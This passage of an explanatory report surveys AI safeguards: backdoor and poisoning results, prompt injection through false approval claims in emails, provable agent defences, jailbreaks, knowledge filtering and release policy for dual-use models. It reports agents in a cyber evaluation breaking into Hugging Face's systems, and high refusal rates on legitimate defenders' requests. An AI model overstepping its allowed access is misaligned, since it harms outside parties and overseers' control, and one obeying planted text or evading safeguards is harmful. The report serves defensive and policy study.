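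This creates a problem for certifying robustness. If a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples and someone could plant such a backdoor in one, the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, yet no practical test could distinguish it from a robust one. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by adding noise to each input instead of trying to verify that the classifier is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar method against backdoors, but the defender has to know how much the attacker will change the input. If the changes are larger, the noise needed to counter them may make the classifier useless.

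Unlike the dishonest firm, an outsider who poisons a dataset does not control the whole training process. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who acts only through the labels on poisoned examples cannot hide a backdoor the way the firm can. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

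The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and may not have any until after an attack. The proof also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned texts around a secret key or alter the model's parameters directly. It therefore limits how far Goldwasser's result applies to ordinary poisoning, but gives developers no way to find a backdoor they know nothing about.

### True and false claims that look alike

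*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data would not stop every prompt injection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. That claim is information rather than an instruction, and the agent should act differently depending on whether it is true.

If the agent has no other evidence, it sees the same text whether the claim is true or false. Let $q$ be the probability that it pays. It then pays a false claim with probability $q$ and rejects a true one with probability $1-q$, so the two error rates add up to 100%, however intelligent the model is. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without blocking some legitimate requests.

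In their tests on an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that adjusted the claimed circumstances reached 96.7%. In another test, the user asked only for a summary, but the emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in 54.0% of these cases, and a version trained to resist prompt injection sent one in 88.2%. Both models replied almost as often to emails without the false claim, so much of the failure came from ignoring the limits of the user's request.

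The argument does not show that agents must always guess, because an agent can get better evidence. It could look for the approval in a company database that outsiders cannot edit, or ask the department head. It could then tell the true claims from the false ones. These checks take time, and someone has to keep the database accurate.

### Exact specifications

Cryptographers can prove that a digital signature is secure because they can define failure exactly. It fails if someone without the key produces a valid signature, and a computer can check whether a signature is valid. The proof shows that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Software engineers can similarly prove that a program meets a written specification, but the proof does not cover anything left out of the specification.

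A rule about which tools an agent may use after reading a stranger's text is easier to define exactly than harmful advice or a misleading summary, and ordinary software can enforce it. Researchers have therefore been able to prove properties of systems that contain models they do not trust, because the proofs hold however the model behaves.

*The LLMbda Calculus* provides a machine-checked proof for a programming language designed for agents. The property is called noninterference. In simplified form, if $T$ is a trusted result and $u$ and $u'$ are any two untrusted inputs, then

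$$\Pr(T \mid u) = \Pr(T \mid u').$$

The proof shows that changing the untrusted text cannot change the probability of any trusted result. It covers the software that runs the agent and calls the model, but not what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. Useful agents also need exceptions to this rule, for example when Bob's address appears only in untrusted notes. The developer must decide what influence to allow the untrusted text, and the proof cannot show that this decision is wise.

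*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a simpler rule. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, software permanently removes its access to every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text. A proof shows that this is enough to protect against attacks that each aim at a single tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof does not apply if a tool's reply depends on what the agent asks, as with most search tools. AI models helped write the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. The researchers still had to check themselves that the formal definitions matched what they meant.

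Guarantees can also fail if a weak model writes part of the defence. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, in systems where the agent's own model writes the security rules. In one such system, Progent, 14 of the 15 models wrote rules that let attacks through. In CaMeL, the programs written by the trusted model failed to run in up to 68% of test cases.

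Xu and colleagues' own system uses ordinary code for enforcement. It guarantees that planted text cannot add an action that changes something, and that every such action uses only recipients, amounts, objects and destinations the user stated. None of 13,935 attacks on AgentDojo tasks succeeded, and the system used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. As with CaMeL, planted text could still make the agent give its user a false answer.

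### What officials, companies and researchers expect

The NCSC said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. These theorems give good reasons for that caution, though none proves that every useful model must remain vulnerable. Wolf's result suggests that making bad behaviour rarer is not enough, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument suggests that an agent will sometimes lack the evidence it needs. The agency's advice to limit what a deceived agent can do is consistent with the positive results, which hold even when the model fails.

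OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely to ever be fully "solved", but it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than people do. These views are compatible because a model could be much harder to fool than a person and still make mistakes. A more intelligent model might notice inconsistencies or know when to check a claim, but it would still have to guess if it had no way to check. Current tests cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's forecast because no maximally intelligent model exists yet.

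Other researchers put more hope in separating instructions from data by design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can learn from untrusted text without letting it change the agent's goals, permissions or rules for using tools. Developers might achieve this by building the distinction into the model or by adding software outside it that controls which text can authorise an action.

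Separation enforced by outside software holds up well against most of the negative results. Wolf's theorem concerns what a model can be made to write, but the software can block a forbidden tool call whatever caused the model to write it. Ball's theorem concerns filters that try to recognise harmful text, and these systems do not need to recognise it. The refund email is harder to handle because a system that ignores its claim of approval will reject honest requests, while a system that accepts the claim can be fooled by a liar.

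Separation also does little against jailbreaks, because the user's request counts as trusted. The harm may be in the reply itself, with no tool call to block.

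## What imperfect safeguards mean for dual-use capabilities

When the attacker is the model's user, a developer depends on refusals, filters and account bans. Testers have got past nearly all the refusals and filters they have attacked, and nobody can prove that a useful model will resist every jailbreak. Some of the abilities these safeguards restrict could do great harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software or planning work with dangerous viruses. If determined people can use these abilities anyway, a developer should base the decision to release a model partly on what it can do without safeguards.

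### Testing the premises

This argument assumes that some people who want to cause harm will get past the safeguards, that the model will then help them about as well as an unguarded one would, and that this help will let them do something they otherwise could not.

Developers largely concede that some people will get past their safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A criminal would therefore need to do more than an expert who finds a jailbreak in a test, because the criminal must also avoid a ban for as long as the project lasts.

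Jailbreaks differ in how much they help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute has found jailbroken answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model, but many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow task. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use in an attack, and how easily people can find it.

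The assumption that a bypass gives an attacker new abilities fails more often. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's filter, but their method would have given an attacker nothing new, because every other model that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. In biology, however, Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

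To find out what a model can do without safeguards, testers need a version that lacks them. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes such a test by an independent group that studies biological risks. OpenAI gave the group several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards. A version with only the outer classifiers switched off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

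SecureBio also asked the versions to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With all safeguards on, every request failed. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although previous models had refused them all. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, which would have mattered as soon as someone got past the classifiers. OpenAI supplied a corrected version within about a week of the first report, before it released the model.

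A developer can also adjust for refusals when scoring a model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, an OpenAI model for biologists, answered 78.3% of questions correctly on a test of risky biological knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of high capability. This adjustment probably overstates what the model knows, since the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but the adjustment prevents refusals from making a capable model look harmless.

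### Ten thousand would-be misusers

Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. Only 100 of the 10,000 have the skill, money and patience to carry out an attack with the model's help. Each of these capable people has a 10% chance of succeeding if they get that help, and everyone else always fails. The table shows how the outcome depends on who gets past the safeguards. All the figures are invented.

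| Who gets through | Capable people among them | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no safeguards) | 100 | 10 | 99.997% |
| 100 people at random | 1 on average | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 people, half of them capable | 50 | 5 | 99.5% |
| The 100 capable people | 100 | 10 | 99.997% |

If the crime is a fraud that costs its victims $50,000, the expected number of successes matters most. Safeguards that stop people at random cut expected losses from $500,000 to $5,000. Even if half of those who get through are capable, the safeguards halve the losses.

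If one success could kill a million people, the last column matters more. Stopping half of the capable attackers then hardly helps, because the other 50 will almost certainly include someone who succeeds. Safeguards that stop people at random do far better, but a 9.5% chance of such a disaster is still much too high.

Real safeguards probably stop unskilled people more often than skilled ones. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. But expertise in viruses and skill at jailbreaking do not always go together. If a working jailbreak becomes public, many people who could never have found it can use it, and the safeguards no longer stop 99%.

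The most capable attackers may also need the model least. Let $g_i$ be the chance that person $i$ gets past the safeguards, $s_i$ the chance that they succeed with the model's help, and $b_i$ the chance that they would succeed without it. The number of successes that the release adds is then

$$\sum_i g_i\,(s_i - b_i).$$

If all 100 capable people get past the safeguards, but each would have had an 8% chance of success even without the model, the release adds two successes instead of ten. The greatest danger comes from people who are skilled enough to get past the safeguards but not to succeed without the model.

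### Vetted access

A developer can limit full capabilities to customers it has vetted. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. A small group of security teams and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards kept, so that they would get only the dangerous capabilities their work required.

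OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber features first, followed by approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra also refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

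GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as Astra but refused only 9.4% of the questions on the biological test, while Astra refused 29.2%. To use it, an organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences and control which of its staff have access. A qualified person must also review the model's output before it influences an experiment or publication.

The main weakness of this approach is that the public version still contains the restricted ability. Someone who fully jailbreaks Fable gets what Mythos offers without being vetted, so the restriction is only as strong as Fable's filters. Anthropic avoided this problem with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by releasing it only to selected organisations, but that left everyone else without it. Vetting also cannot rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account at an approved company.

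Vetting may also exclude people who should have access. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program might benefit greatly from a tool that finds flaws but have no company to vouch for them. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch.

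### Removing knowledge before training

If a model never learns something dangerous, a jailbreak cannot bring it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove dual-use biology. Software searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. A milder version had a classifier review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. This review took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

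The researchers tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on biology papers. Such training had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, often far fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after the main training, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

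However, 10,000 steps is not much training for a model of this size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of texts and the skill to train a model on it, which may be harder to get than the money.

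Maiwald and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some leave virus data out of the training set for safety. The researchers trained models without viral proteins and then fine-tuned them on the missing data. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost at most about $80 in computing. Filtering weakened the larger models' ability with viral proteins more, and restoring it cost more, so filtering may work better as models grow.

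Developers can also try to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text of a model with 1 billion parameters and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during its main training. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to attacks on larger models, but if it did, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, which might deter a curious individual but not an organised group.

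An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. A model could still help by explaining the passage or combining it with hundreds of others.

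This limitation can be useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores another method, which concentrates the knowledge in a small part of the model that the developer can remove. The developer could then give vetted customers the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. Unlike Fable, the public version would lack the restricted ability, so an attacker would gain much less by jailbreaking it.

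Filtering training data is probably less suitable for cyber capabilities. A model that can read code well enough to repair it can also find weaknesses in it, and a developer could not remove all the text that teaches this skill without making the model a poor programmer. Even in biology, unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore proposes removing individual tokens rather than whole documents.

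### Open-weight models

The filters and bans that protect a hosted model do not work for an open-weight one, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The case for judging a model without its safeguards is therefore strongest for open-weight models. Knowledge filtering is one of the few measures that still have some effect after release.

Open weights also have benefits. Users can keep their data on their own computers, adapt a model to their work and rely on it not to change. Researchers can examine the model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and some safety research depends on this.

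In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the leading open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not the leading model even then, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was probably more than seven months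 behind the leading model on this harder test.

The estimate does not show how long open-weight models will take to match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. CAISI, a US government centre, reached a similar result in a broader comparison. It judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier.

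Safeguards hardly affected the UK institute's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. The models were also cheap to use. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An open-weight release adds little danger if people can already download equally capable models. The first release to make a dangerous ability freely available adds much more, and the developer cannot undo it if the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

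### Using the delay in cybersecurity and biology

The "adaptation buffer" before open-weight models catch up is most useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Once a user installs the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw on the user's computer, however capable their models are.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in November 2026. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* in The Indian Express, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Attackers with a comparable model could run the same search,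 so defenders gain only if they search first and get the fixes installed.

Fixing a vulnerability takes much longer than finding one. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check each report and test each fix. Hospitals and factories may run old software for years because replacing it would interrupt their work. A four-month lead can therefore protect a browser that updates itself but do little for the equipment in a water plant.

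Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Researchers have to develop a vaccine or treatment for each new threat, test it, manufacture it and get it to people, which usually takes far longer than four to seven months. Defenders also can't prepare for every possible pathogen in advance. But an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, which gives authorities other chances to intervene.

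One of these chances is the screening of DNA orders, which models may weaken. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading screening software. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, a research organisation, thinks no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon. RAND recommends combining restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

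Some of this work has begun. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind for work on pandemic preparedness. But funding a laboratory is quicker than stockpiling vaccines, and these projects will probably take years to make a large difference.

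Defensive and harmful work are also hard to separate in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Vaccine researchers' work may look the same as an attacker's, so an AI developer who wants to help them must decide whom to trust.

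These differences are a reason to give cyber defenders early access, even if some of the capability leaks, because defenders can remove many of the flaws that attackers would use. In biology, the case for strict limits is stronger because a leak could do harm long before a defence was ready.

### Withholding or postponing a release

A developer can also withhold a model until its safeguards improve. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Even a short delay can help if testers use it well, as SecureBio did when it found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks before the model's release.

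The strongest objection to delaying release is that one company can't withhold an ability for long if others are developing it. If open-weight models reach the same level in four to seven months, a company that waits a year gives up most of the time its model could have helped defenders. Delay works better if the leading developers all wait, or if the company gives defenders access before the public.

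Withholding a model from customers does not make it safe inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to better isolate its systems and expand monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

Governments can also impose a delay, but they know less about the model than its developer does. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 left the company no time to find a narrower solution. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Customers lost access to a useful model for more than two weeks.

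### The burden on legitimate users

Most people who ask about viruses or software flaws have honest reasons, so refusals mostly affect them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models have been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. Anthropic's revised biology filter for Fable 5 cut blocked requests by about 85%, but the company said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

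A criminal refused by one model can often use another. If an open-weight model available to the criminal is nearly as good, the refusal prevents little harm and deprives honest users of a better tool. In cybersecurity, refusals may even increase the danger, because a flaw can stay open to attackers when a maintainer can't get help finding it.

Developers can soften the effect of a block by having a less capable model answer instead, as happened in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions at launch. But that figure is an average over all sessions, and the filter affects some users more than others. A virologist may encounter it all day, even if someone planning a holiday never notices it.

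Anthropic also says that the alternative to Fable's broad biology filter was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. If so, biologists lost little, since they would have had to wait either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. That is a good defence of a broad filter at launch, but it weakens the longer the filter stays in place.

The rest of the disagreement is about how likely a disaster is. If safeguards lower the chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion by one in 10,000, they prevent an expected loss of $100 million, which could justify a lot of inconvenience. If they lower it by one in 10 million, they prevent an expected loss of only $100,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so people who agree on how much of a burden the safeguards are can still disagree about whether they are worthwhile.

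### What frameworks and laws require

Developers have set their own rules for when safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, the company must also do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

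The framework partly applies the argument about unguarded models, because the capability level determines how strong the safeguards must be. But OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. A group of its leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on classifiers and monitoring to deal with the rest, and concluded that the whole system was good enough for release.

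A US executive order of June 2026 created a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Matt O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order describes participation as voluntary. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI did so, but said such a process should not become the long-term norm.

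Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. These commitments are also voluntary, though the company wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. It also points out that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that the US government can still use export controls to force a company to act within hours.

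Some laws impose general duties on developers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including open-weight models, to test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Neither law specifies how long a safeguard must withstand an expert attack. A developer could therefore probably comply while knowing that experts can break its safeguards, as long as it had assessed the remaining danger and taken reasonable steps to reduce it.
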